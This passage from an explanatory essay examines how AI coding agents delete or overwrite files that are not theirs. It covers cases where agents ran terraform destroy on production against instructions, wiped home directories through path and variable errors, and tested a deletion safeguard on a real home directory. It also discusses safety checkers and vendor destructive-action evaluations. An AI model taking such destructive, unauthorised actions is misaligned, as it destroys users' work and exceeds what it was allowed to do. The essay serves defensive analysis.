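4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev didn't notice.
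5. The agent ran into trouble deleting the duplicates individually and switched to `terraform destroy`. Its reasoning was that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner.

The older state file listed the production system. The command deleted the network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of student submissions. The automatic database snapshots disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

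In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. His two accounts differ slightly on the last step. In the blog post, he saw the agent turn to `terraform destroy` and didn't stop it, while in the interview, the agent proposed the command and he agreed. In both, he believed the command would remove only the duplicates.

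Production was lost because the agent replaced the new computer's incomplete state file with a fuller and more accurate one. If the incomplete file had stayed in place, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed the duplicates and spared the course platform. Fortune (2026) blamed a small setup mistake that confused the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete. That describes the missing state file, which explains why the duplicates existed but not why production was deleted.

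Both state files were accurate, but after the swap the agent had a list of everything Terraform managed for the project, when it needed a list of what it had created that evening. The agent argued that Terraform had created the resources, which was true of the duplicates but also of the production database.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a person to confirm. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. Anyone who had read the list would have seen a production database on it. The agent could also have used the list to catch the mistake, since it had just spent some time working out which resources were new.

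### Records that outlast ownership

A record can also correctly show that an agent created a file but miss that the file now belongs to the user. In *Undo suggestion deletes entire file after accepting a created file*, a Cursor user reports that the agent created a file, the user accepted it, and the agent then suggested a tiny change, such as one extra space. When the user clicked "Undo" on that suggestion, Cursor deleted the whole file. It had reverted to the state before the agent created the file, as though the user had never accepted it. A forum reply in *Rejecting file edits can delete entire file* describes a similar failure as a known bug that Cursor fixed in version 2.5.

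A perfect creation record would not have prevented this, because the agent had created the file. The file was a proposal until the user accepted it, and then it became part of the project. The same change happens more gradually when an agent writes a rough script on Monday and the user has built on it by Friday. A creation record shows that the agent made the script, but not whether anybody still wants it.

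### How sure an agent should be before deleting

An agent is rarely certain that an item is its own, so it helps to work out how much confidence a deletion requires. Let p be the probability that the item is the agent's own residue, L the harm from deleting an item that isn't, and r the harm from leaving a piece of residue behind. Assume correct choices do no harm.

- If the agent deletes the item, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L.
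- If the agent leaves it, the expected cost is p × r.

Deleting is better when (1 − p) × L is less than p × r, which rearranges to:

p > L / (L + r)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrongful deletion is than a leftover:

| Cost of a wrongful deletion, compared with a leftover | Confidence needed to delete |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 90.9% |
| 100 times | 99.0% |
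| 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% |

These ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured L and r for typical files. A ratio of 1,000 seems reasonable for a document with no other copy, if the document took several hours to write and a leftover takes up a few seconds of the user's time. If the user can easily get the file back, L is much smaller and the agent doesn't need to be as sure before deleting it. The agent also needs less certainty to remove an expensive server that was left running, because the expense raises r.

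Even 99.9% confidence leaves a considerable risk over many deletions. If an agent makes 200 independent deletions, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, there is about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one loss. On average this is no worse than leaving all 200 items in place, because at the threshold the expected harm from deleting an item equals that from leaving it. Someone who would much rather have 200 stray files than an 18% chance of losing a document has set L, the weight given to a loss, too low. To keep the chance of any loss across 200 deletions below 1%, the agent would need to be about 99.995% sure of each.

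Real mistakes are often not independent. If an agent applies one naming rule to 200 files and the rule is wrong, the agent may misjudge all of them. In the extreme case, a single judgement with a 99.9% chance of being right determines whether every file is wrongly deleted. The chance of any loss then falls to 0.1%, but the loss would be the whole folder. The DataTalks.Club incident was much closer to this case, since one mistaken belief about a state file led to the deletion of everything on the list.

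Agents probably can't judge ownership to within a tenth of a percent from names and dates. OpenAI tests whether its models can complete a task without overwriting user changes that testers have planted in the way. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 on avoiding overwrites, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.73. The planted changes make this test harder than everyday work, and it doesn't measure confidence about ownership, so the scores can't be compared directly with the threshold. But they suggest that an agent should have a record to check before it deletes anything valuable.

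### Keeping a record of creation

The simplest record is a creation manifest, a list to which the agent or harness adds each item when creating it. At the end, the agent deletes only what is on the list. The manifest should be a file on disk so that it survives context compaction. It is more useful if it also stores a fingerprint of each file (a short code computed from the contents), because a different fingerprint later shows that the file has changed since.

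An agent that keeps its own list of the files it creates will miss those its commands create indirectly, such as the output of a build. A file system can record these too, because every change passes through it. YoloFS, an experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built, keeps a journal of every file that an agent's commands create, replace, delete or rename, whichever program makes the change. Ordinary snapshots are a weaker substitute because comparing two of them doesn't separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

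Agents also create cloud resources, and they can give each one a session tag, a label identifying the session that created it. Tags would have helped Grigorev's agent distinguish that evening's duplicates from the production system if it had tagged the duplicates when it created them and deleted by tag. However, some kinds of resource don't accept tags, and a copy of a tagged resource may carry the same tag even if a colleague made it.

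An agent doesn't need to keep a list of the scratch files it creates if it puts them all in one new folder and removes that folder when it has finished. This works well for test scripts and intermediate data, as long as the user doesn't save anything there and the agent moves the deliverable out first. Some files have to go elsewhere, because package managers install software in shared folders and many programs expect their settings in a fixed place.

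All three methods can be unreliable for changes to existing things and for reused names. If an agent adds two lines to a user's settings file, only those lines are its own to remove. If it creates and deletes `notes.txt` but leaves the entry in its manifest, a new file that the user saves under the same name would be listed as the agent's. A creation record also doesn't show whether something is still in use. Zhong and colleagues include a case in which a sub-agent, a helper started by another agent, broke the session by deleting its own worktree while the session was still working in it.

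The default rules in Claude Code's auto mode block an agent from modifying shared resources or jobs that it didn't create. The model that applies these rules receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because an agent that has mistaken a colleague's branch for its own could argue persuasively that the branch is "definitely agent-owned". Anthropic also withholds the results of the tool calls, to keep out hostile instructions. The checker therefore can't tell whether the agent 
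looked up a job number that the user never mentioned or made it up. If a cluster assigns a number when the agent submits a job, that number appears only in the hidden result, so the checker can't match the submission to a later request to cancel the job.

This weakness now affects many people, since Anthropic extended the check to its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A harness could partly fix it by recording the job number itself and giving the checker that number without the surrounding text.

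## When a deletion command reaches the wrong files

An agent can correctly identify its own files and still delete others, because other programs interpret the file names in its commands. A shell replaces shorthand and variables with full paths, a second shell may split the same text differently, and the file system follows links to other places on the disk. In several incidents since late 2025, an agent tried to remove a stray folder or a temporary copy and removed a home directory or a whole project. For most of these incidents, the only accounts come from the users who lost files, but OpenAI has confirmed the cause of one group of them.

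### Recursive forced deletion

The command `rm -rf` works recursively, deleting everything in a folder and its subfolders before removing the folder itself. It gives no error if the target is missing. On Windows, `rmdir /s /q` and PowerShell's `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` do much the same.

Agents often get paths wrong without doing harm. Slides from UT Austin describe a case in which Claude Code started the Bash shell on Windows. Windows separates the entries in its list of program folders with semicolons, but Bash uses colons. Bash therefore split the list at the colon in every `C:` and could no longer find `git`. The developer needed about ten patches to a startup script to fix this, but lost no files.

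An agent that reads from the wrong path gets an error or unexpected text, so it can correct the path and try again. If it deletes the wrong path, the files are gone before it sees the result. It may not notice the mistake, because `rm -rf` prints nothing when it succeeds, whichever folder it deleted.

Mistakes in a path also tend to make the target bigger. If `/home/ana/project/tmp` loses its last part, it becomes `/home/ana/project`, which contains the rest of Ana's work on the project. Listing that folder by mistake only wastes a moment, but deleting it destroys the project. Symbols with special meanings in shells and file systems are also risky because many stand for large folders: `~` is the home directory, `.` is the current folder, and a lone `\` is the root of a Windows drive.

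File permissions can keep a mistaken command from deleting the operating system, which can be reinstalled, but they don't protect the user's own files, which may have no other copy. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a bug report that the developer Mike Wolak filed in October 2025, after Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of his Ubuntu system. The log showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, but the command deleted every file that belonged to the user.

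Files deleted from a solid-state drive often can't be recovered. The computer uses a command called TRIM to tell the drive which blocks no longer hold files, and the drive can then erase them. The CyberSec Guru describes a user whose recovery software could still list the names of files that Claude Code had deleted but found only zeros in place of their contents. The agent had detected that files were disappearing and tried to kill the process, but the deletion ran for four minutes.

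### A folder named "~"

In a Unix shell, `~` is shorthand for the user's home directory. The shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the full path before it starts the command, so `rm` never receives the tilde. Most other programs treat the character literally. If a script saves something to `~/cache` without expanding the tilde, it can create a folder named `~` inside the current folder.

In November 2025, a user reported in Claude Code's public bug tracker (issue 12637, summarised by Docker) that the agent had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to remove the folder, it ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks around the tilde. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory, and `rm` deleted that directory instead.

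The agent was right about ownership, because it had made the folder and nobody wanted it. A creation manifest listing `~` would have been accurate but would not have prevented the loss. The agent needed to keep the shell from expanding the name, either by quoting it or by writing `./~`, which means the item called `~` in the current folder. A manifest is safer if it stores full paths, such as `/home/ana/project/~`, because the shell expands a tilde only at the start of a word.

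A similar command destroyed most of a Mac user's files in December 2025. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Claude's later diagnosis that it had "accidentally included" the home directory (`~/`). The deletion also removed the Mac's store of passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service.

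Without the slash that Docker blames, `~` at the end of the command would still have pointed to the same folder. Nobody has established why the agent added `~/`. Docker suggests, among other things, that the agent may have taken "clean up" to include the home directory. It is also possible, though only a guess, that the repository contained a stray folder named `~`, as in issue 12637, and that the agent listed it along with the other three items.

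### When HOME has two values

An environment variable is a named value that programs can look up. HOME holds the path of the user's home directory, and many programs use it to decide where to keep their settings. A developer who wants to test such a program without touching the real settings can point HOME at an empty temporary folder. This keeps the test's footprint small, but somebody then has to delete the temporary folder. The command `rm -rf "$HOME"` does that only while the changed value lasts, and it can lapse in several ways:

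| What the agent runs | Why the real home directory is deleted |
|---|---|
| `HOME=/tmp/test run-tests`, then `rm -rf "$HOME"` | The new value applies only to `run-tests` |
| `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"` | The shell fills in `$HOME` before the new value takes effect |
| `export HOME=/tmp/test` in one tool call, then `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the next | If the harness opens a new shell for each call, HOME starts again with its original value |

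OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models made a mistake of this kind soon after their release on 9 July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. In his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the model tries to override HOME to define a temporary directory and then "makes an honest mistake and mistakenly deletes $HOME instead". Sottiaux does not say how the mistake happens, and any of the three sequences in the table would fit his description.

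He said the deletions most commonly occurred when users ran Codex with full access, no sandbox and no auto review, a feature that checks high-risk actions and can reject them. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* overstates this as "almost always". He also called the incidents extremely rare, but did not say how many sessions ran in each mode. The other modes are plausibly much safer, since a sandbox can block changes to the home directory, but his statement does not show by how much.

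The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory on 10 July. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running GPT-5.6 Sol on a cleanup task in Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode. A sub-agent meant to review the work reportedly expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the command before it finished. If the sub-agent wrote out the full path itself, the command contained no variable for a checker to flag.

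The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connects the deletions to a warning in OpenAI's system card that the model may take destructive alternatives instead of asking. But in the system card's virtual machine case, the agent knowingly chose machines the user had not named, whereas in Sottiaux's explanation it meant to delete its own temporary folder. A model trained to ask before deleting a user's files might not ask in the second case, because it would not expect the command to affect them.

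The HOME mistake would have been much less dangerous if the agent had used a new variable name. If an agent stores its temporary folder's path in `TEST_HOME` and the value gets lost, `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"` has an empty target and deletes nothing. If it reuses `HOME` instead, the command targets the user's home folder when the value gets lost, and that folder holds nearly all their files.

A new variable name does not remove the risk entirely. To empty a folder without removing it, an agent might write `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"/*`, where the asterisk stands for every non-hidden item inside. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which targets every top-level folder on the machine. The usual Linux version of `rm` blocks the deletion of `/` itself but not `/*`. Writing the variable as `${TEST_HOME:?}` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable has no value.

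### Testing a safeguard on a real home directory

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory while trying to deal with leftover files from his agents, which kept filling `/tmp`, the shared folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of data. In a thread on X, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would later delete.

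Fable pointed out that an agent might stay open for a week and lose files it was still using. It wrote a script to detect active agents and delay the deletion, which Guillemot found too complicated. Fable then started an adversarial review of its design without being asked. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and the harness switched from Fable to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

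A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to something elsewhere, so a script that follows one out of `/tmp` could delete files outside it. Opus 4.8 noticed this danger and wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`. Guillemot says the agent then told the script to delete his home directory, to prove that it would refuse, and the safeguard failed.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* instead attributes the deletion to a "fatal variable collision". A collision happens when two parts of a script use the same variable for different things. For example, a test might store the home directory's path in a variable to check that the safeguard refuses to delete it, then use the same variable in its cleanup step as if it held the path to the test's temporary folder. The cleanup would then delete the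 home directory even if the safeguard had correctly refused to.

These accounts call for different repairs. If the safeguard let the deletion through, its rule for recognising `/tmp` was wrong. If the cleanup step did the damage, the rule may have been correct, but the agent didn't apply it to one deletion. Guillemot found it ironic that the script had left only `/tmp` intact, which was full of the junk he wanted to remove. Both accounts can explain why `/tmp` survived, since it is outside the home directory.

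Either way, the agent chose a test that would be disastrous if it failed. It could have tested the same rule at no risk by creating a folder of worthless files outside `/tmp` and trying to delete that. Guillemot recovered much of his work from GitHub and from fragments elsewhere on the disk.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, which is possible, but newer models have made comparable mistakes. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes one from earlier the same month, based on a Reddit post. A user had asked Opus 5 to make a backup. The agent concluded that it had saved the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove the misplaced copy.

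That folder was the user's own profile. Some Unix-style shells on Windows write `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`, and the agent apparently mistook the unfamiliar spelling for a stray folder it had created. A manifest that compares paths as plain text would also fail here, because it would treat the two spellings as different folders. The harness would need to convert both paths to a standard form before comparing them.

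### Links that lead out of the folder

A deletion command that names the right folder can still delete files outside it if the folder contains a link. Windows has a kind of link called a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another one. Developers use junctions to copy a project without duplicating all its files. To remove such a copy safely, a program has to delete each junction without entering it.

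In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted files from a live project when asked to update its mirror, a second copy of the project. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that first deleted the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to other folders, and the new script followed them into the live project.

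The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218, or 87%, as live project files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the task as rebuilding a test environment for software that analyses historical stock-options data. This fits Antipov's account if the mirror was part of that environment. In both accounts the agent was replacing something disposable, and Antipov says it deleted the live files when it removed the old copy.

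The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server, so version control did not protect even committed work. TechRadar notes that the author has since deleted the Reddit post. Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss, but the mechanism is credible even if the figures are inexact.

A script can easily miss a junction even if it checks for symbolic links. Python's standard test for a symbolic link, for example, returns "false" for a junction, so code that skips symbolic links and enters every other folder will follow the junction out of the copy. The developer yurukusa, who publishes safety add-ons for Claude Code, lists an earlier case from the same bug tracker in which a project subfolder was a junction to the user's home directory. Claude followed it and deleted everything there.

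Symbolic links can also mislead an agent about which files are duplicates. *The Symlink Trap* (timetobuildbob) describes a cleanup script that compared the contents of files in two places and treated matching files as copies. Python follows symbolic links when it opens a file, so the script sometimes compared a file with itself and found a match when there was no second copy. As with other path errors, following the link did no damage until the script used the result to decide what to delete.

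### Arguments that change between shells

An argument is a piece of text that tells a command what to act on, such as the name of a folder. Every shell has its own rules for where an argument begins and ends. On Windows, agents often pass a command through two shells, PowerShell and the older Command Prompt, and a name that is safe in one may mean something else in the other.

The user report *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a Codex agent that tried to remove a small test folder called `qa,comma`. The agent ran `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`, which passed through PowerShell and Command Prompt to `rmdir`. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, much longer than a small folder should take. The workspace folder still existed afterwards, but nearly everything in it was gone.

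The user suspects that the folder's name got lost between the shells and that `rmdir` acted on the current folder instead. This is consistent with the empty workspace, because Windows will not remove a folder that a program is working in but can delete its contents. However, `rmdir` with no target reports a syntax error and deletes nothing, so something else must have taken the name's place.

The backslashes are one possible cause. The agent added them to mark the inner quotation marks as part of the text, which works in many programming languages but not in PowerShell. PowerShell can therefore end the quoted text just before `qa`, leaving the command `rmdir /s /q \`, in which the lone backslash means the root of the current drive. This explanation is uncertain for the Codex case because the user mentions no losses outside the workspace. An OpenAI staff member replied that other users had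 reported similar problems and that the company would investigate.

The same command appears in a report about Antigravity, Google's coding agent. In *CRITICAL BUG*, posted on Google's developer forum, a user describes an automated download that hit a minor error in July 2026. The user told the agent to stop, "delete the local working folders created in this session", and start again. Instead, the agent deleted personal folders and Windows system files from the `C:` drive.

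In an explanation the user pasted into the thread, the agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \` because of a syntax error. A model's account of its past mistakes is weak evidence, since it can produce a plausible cause for almost anything. This explanation is more believable than most because the command would cause the damage the user describes, and the agent said it had reviewed the log.

Other parts of the report are less consistent. The user first called the loss irreversible but later recovered most of the files from cloud storage. Windows still had to be reinstalled. The user also first said that the agent ran the command without asking, then said that its frequent permission requests had led them to keep clicking "approve", so it is unclear whether anyone saw the command before it ran. Even if the user did see it, a single backslash at the end of a line is easy to miss.

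Two more user reports describe similar outcomes in less detail. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe says that an agent tried to remove a folder called `[id]` but deleted a whole web application with `rd`, a short form of `rmdir`. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student says that they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project, and it began deleting the `C:` drive and destroyed 700 GB. Neither report establishes how the deletion came to target the wrong files.

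Several of these cases involve names with characters that at least one shell treats specially, such as `~`, `qa,comma` and `[id]`. Agents often create such names on purpose to test whether a program can handle them. An agent can avoid much of the trouble by deleting the folder without going through a second shell. The Codex user recommends PowerShell's `Remove-Item -LiteralPath` with a full path. The `-LiteralPath` option takes the name exactly as written instead of treating brackets as a search pattern.

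### What the vendors' checks can catch

Anthropic added a check for one of these errors just before Shumer's loss. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes*, versions 2.1.203 to 2.1.205, released around 7 and 8 July 2026, make Claude Code ask the user before running `rm -rf` with unresolved variables in auto mode. This should catch the empty variable that turns the path to a folder's contents into `/*`. It may not catch `$HOME`, depending on what "unresolved" means, because HOME nearly always has a value, though not always the one the agent expects.

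OpenAI's response was broader. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux's initial plans for new wording in the model's standing instructions, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

The available details of the August fixes are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI removed a way for users to turn on full access unintentionally. If so, some people may have been running Codex without protection by accident, which would weaken the argument that they knowingly accepted the risk.

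Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes the changes a little differently. According to the article, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, tightened automated checks on high-risk deletions, and added safety training through reinforcement learning. A check on high-risk deletions covers fewer cases than a check on every deletion, and neither summary explains what Codex compares the target with.

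The Codex user who lost the workspace proposed a more specific rule. Before any recursive deletion, the agent should work out the full path, log it, and refuse to continue if the target is a drive root, the workspace, the workspace's parent or the current folder. Adding the home directory to that list would cover most of the known cases. It would not cover a junction inside a disposable folder, because the folder named in the command is the right one:

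| Error | Ask about unresolved variables | Refuse to delete home, workspace or drive roots | Never follow links while deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unquoted `~` | Doesn't help | Prevents it | Doesn't help |
| HOME returns to its original value | May help | Prevents it | Doesn't help |
| An empty variable before `/*` | Prompts the user | Prevents it if the check expands the pattern | Doesn't help |
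| A junction inside a disposable copy | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Prevents it |
| A folder name turns into `\` | Doesn't help | Prevents it if the check sees the final argument | Doesn't help |

If the harness checks the text the agent wrote, it finds only `qa,comma`, which gives no reason to block the command. It has to check the target after the last shell has processed it, which is difficult when the harness starts only the first shell.

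Deletions are even harder to catch when a script makes them, because a harness that looks for dangerous commands would have to read the script and predict what it would do. In the junction case, the agent wrote a program to delete the files, so the command it ran may not have contained `rm` or `rmdir`. A sandbox can restrict deletions by any program, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

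In case every check fails, the user who lost the workspace also suggested that the agent stop if a recursive deletion takes much longer than expected, do no further cleanup and report the state of the files. In that user's case, the agent's deletion command timed out, and a second attempt followed.

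## Undoing changes and restoring an earlier state

An agent only needs to know where a scratch file is to delete it, but to undo an edit, it also needs to know what the file contained before and which changes since then are its own.

An agent can't always work out a document's earlier contents from its current ones. Suppose a user asks for British spelling, and the agent replaces every "color" in a document with "colour". If the document had five instances of "color" and three of "colour", it now has eight of "colour", and nothing in the text shows which five to change back. An operation has an inverse only if different starting points always lead to different results, and here a document with eight instances of "color" would have ended up the same. The agent can restore the original only from a saved copy, such as one in a version history.

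A saved copy of a file is enough to undo changes only while nobody else is working on the file. Waghmare and Sufi's experiment showed that restoring the whole file from a copy erases whatever other people have added since the copy was saved.

### What three Git commands discard

Coding agents usually undo changes with Git. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. Its examples are `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and a forced push.

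Consider a project in which a user and an agent have both made changes since the last commit:

- The agent has edited `parser.py` and created `scratch.py`.
- The user has edited `intro.md` and `budget.csv` and created `notes.md`.
- Both have edited `summary.md`, in different paragraphs.
- The file `.env` holds the user's passwords, and the project's settings tell Git to ignore it.

The user has also run `git add budget.csv`, which copies the edited file into Git's index, a holding area for the next commit. The agent now decides that its approach was wrong and wants to undo its own work. The last column shows what it should achieve:

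| File | `git checkout -- .` | `git reset --hard` | `git clean -fd` | Undoing only the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parser.py` (agent's edit) | Edit lost | Edit lost | Unchanged | Edit removed |
| `scratch.py` (agent's new file) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deleted | Deleted |
| `summary.md` (both edited) | Both edits lost | Both edits lost | Unchanged | Only the agent's edit removed |
| `intro.md` (user's edit) | Edit lost | Edit lost | Unchanged | Unchanged |
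| `budget.csv` (user's edit, in the index) | Unchanged | Edit lost | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `notes.md` (user's new file) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deleted | Unchanged |
| `.env` (ignored by Git) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

`git checkout -- .` overwrites the tracked files in the current folder with the versions in the index, so the edit to `budget.csv` survives. `git reset --hard` returns both the index and the tracked files to the last commit across the whole project, even if the agent runs it from a subfolder.

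If the agent runs `git reset --hard` and then `git clean -fd`, it deletes all its own work and four pieces of the user's work. Git then reports a clean worktree, which the Codex prompt of May 2025 required. Adding `-x` to the second command, as in OpenAI's example, would also delete the passwords.

Git can help with only one of these losses, `budget.csv`, because it never had a copy of the other three. It stored the file's contents when the user ran `git add`, and a person who knows where to look can usually recover them for a couple of weeks.

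The agent could safely do most of the cleanup by naming individual files. `git checkout -- parser.py` reverts one file, and `rm scratch.py` deletes one. `summary.md` is harder, because Git can show which lines have changed since the last commit but not whether the user or the agent changed them. The agent needs its own record of its edits. Editing tools often provide one, since a typical call contains both the old text and the new. If the call is still in its context, the agent can swap the old text back in. If the user has since rewritten the same sentence, the agent can't determine the right result and has to ask.

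Committed work is easier to undo. `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses an earlier one and keeps the later commits. If the reversal conflicts with those later commits, the command stops until the conflict is resolved. An agent can instead move its branch back to an earlier commit and run `git push --force`, which leaves a tidier history. But the forced push replaces the shared branch with the agent's version, removing any commits that colleagues have added to that branch in the meantime.

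### How OpenAI tests for destructive actions

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits made during the session. It therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. To check the training, the company built an evaluation of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

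The scores rose slowly at first. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model with the new training, scored 0.75. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported a score of 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

GPT-5.3-Codex then reached 0.88. The training method was the same, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also describes new instructions in the Codex command-line program that tell the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these instructions.

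An agent can do well on this kind of test by leaving everything alone. That is a good habit when it is adding a feature, but no help when the user wants something undone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to revert its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. The company trained its agents on this task as well, with "implicit" user work, which presumably means changes that nobody points out to the agent. It reports two extra scores, one for perfect reversion and one for preserving the user's work:

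| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions but worse on both of the other measures. A model can learn to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary work and still destroy them when its task is to revert something. The new instructions do not seem to have made GPT-5.3-Codex too cautious to revert anything, because it should then have scored well on preserving the user's work, and it scored 0.08.

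GPT-5.5's improvement is also narrower than the jump from 0.18 to 0.52 suggests. If these scores are shares of runs, and a perfect reversion has to preserve the user's work, then among runs that kept the user's work intact, GPT-5.4 Thinking reverted perfectly in about a third and GPT-5.5 in about nine in ten. Most of the gain therefore came from GPT-5.5 undoing its own changes completely. The share of runs in which the user's work survived rose by only four points, and the work still didn't survive in 43% of runs. OpenAI chose challenging sessions for this test, so everyday losses should be much rarer, but agents do worst when a user asks them to back out of a long, messy session.

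The evaluation changed again for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, when OpenAI planted user changes in the agent's way. It also dropped the extra cautious prompting that it had used with earlier models, having trained GPT-5.6 to manage without it. A combined score counts a run as a success only if the agent also completes the task correctly:

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
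|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, but Sol's failure rate was about two-fifths higher, at 17% compared with 12%. The combined scores are low for every model, since about half of the runs that spared the user's data did not produce a correct result. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier series because both the prompting and the scoring changed. OpenAI also didn't repeat the reversion test for GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether the newer models became better at undoing their own work.

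The test would also probably miss the accidents users reported within days of GPT-5.6's release. It measures whether an agent overwrites data in its task environment, but in those accidents agents deleted home directories because paths led to unintended locations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a different test of destructive actions, in which an agent works in realistic office applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks use ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to induce mistakes, but each can be completed safely. The rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4% for both Terra and Luna, and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. When the agents also received a confirmation policy listing the actions that need the user's approval, the rate was 0.0% for all four.

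That is encouraging evidence for asking first, but it is weak evidence about undoing because none of the listed applications resembles a folder of half-finished code. A low rate of destructive actions in a sales program also can't be compared with an avoidance score in a coding task. Neither the Astra card nor OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the older evaluation among its model safety tests.

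### Making amends instead of going back

Git can store exact earlier versions of a file. A booking system or an email account can't be restored in the same way, because other people act on each change as soon as it appears. Database researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed.

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If one fails halfway, the database rolls it back, and nobody else ever sees the partial result. To guarantee this, many databases lock the data until the transaction finishes, so a transaction that takes hours can hold up everyone else. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such a job into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. For each step the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, to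 make up for it. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction counteracts an earlier step but doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 free seats. An agent books one, leaving 39, and then another customer books one, leaving 38. If the agent cancels by restoring the number it first saw, the database shows 40 free seats although the other customer has one of them. It should instead add one seat to the current number, giving 39, which preserves the other customer's booking.

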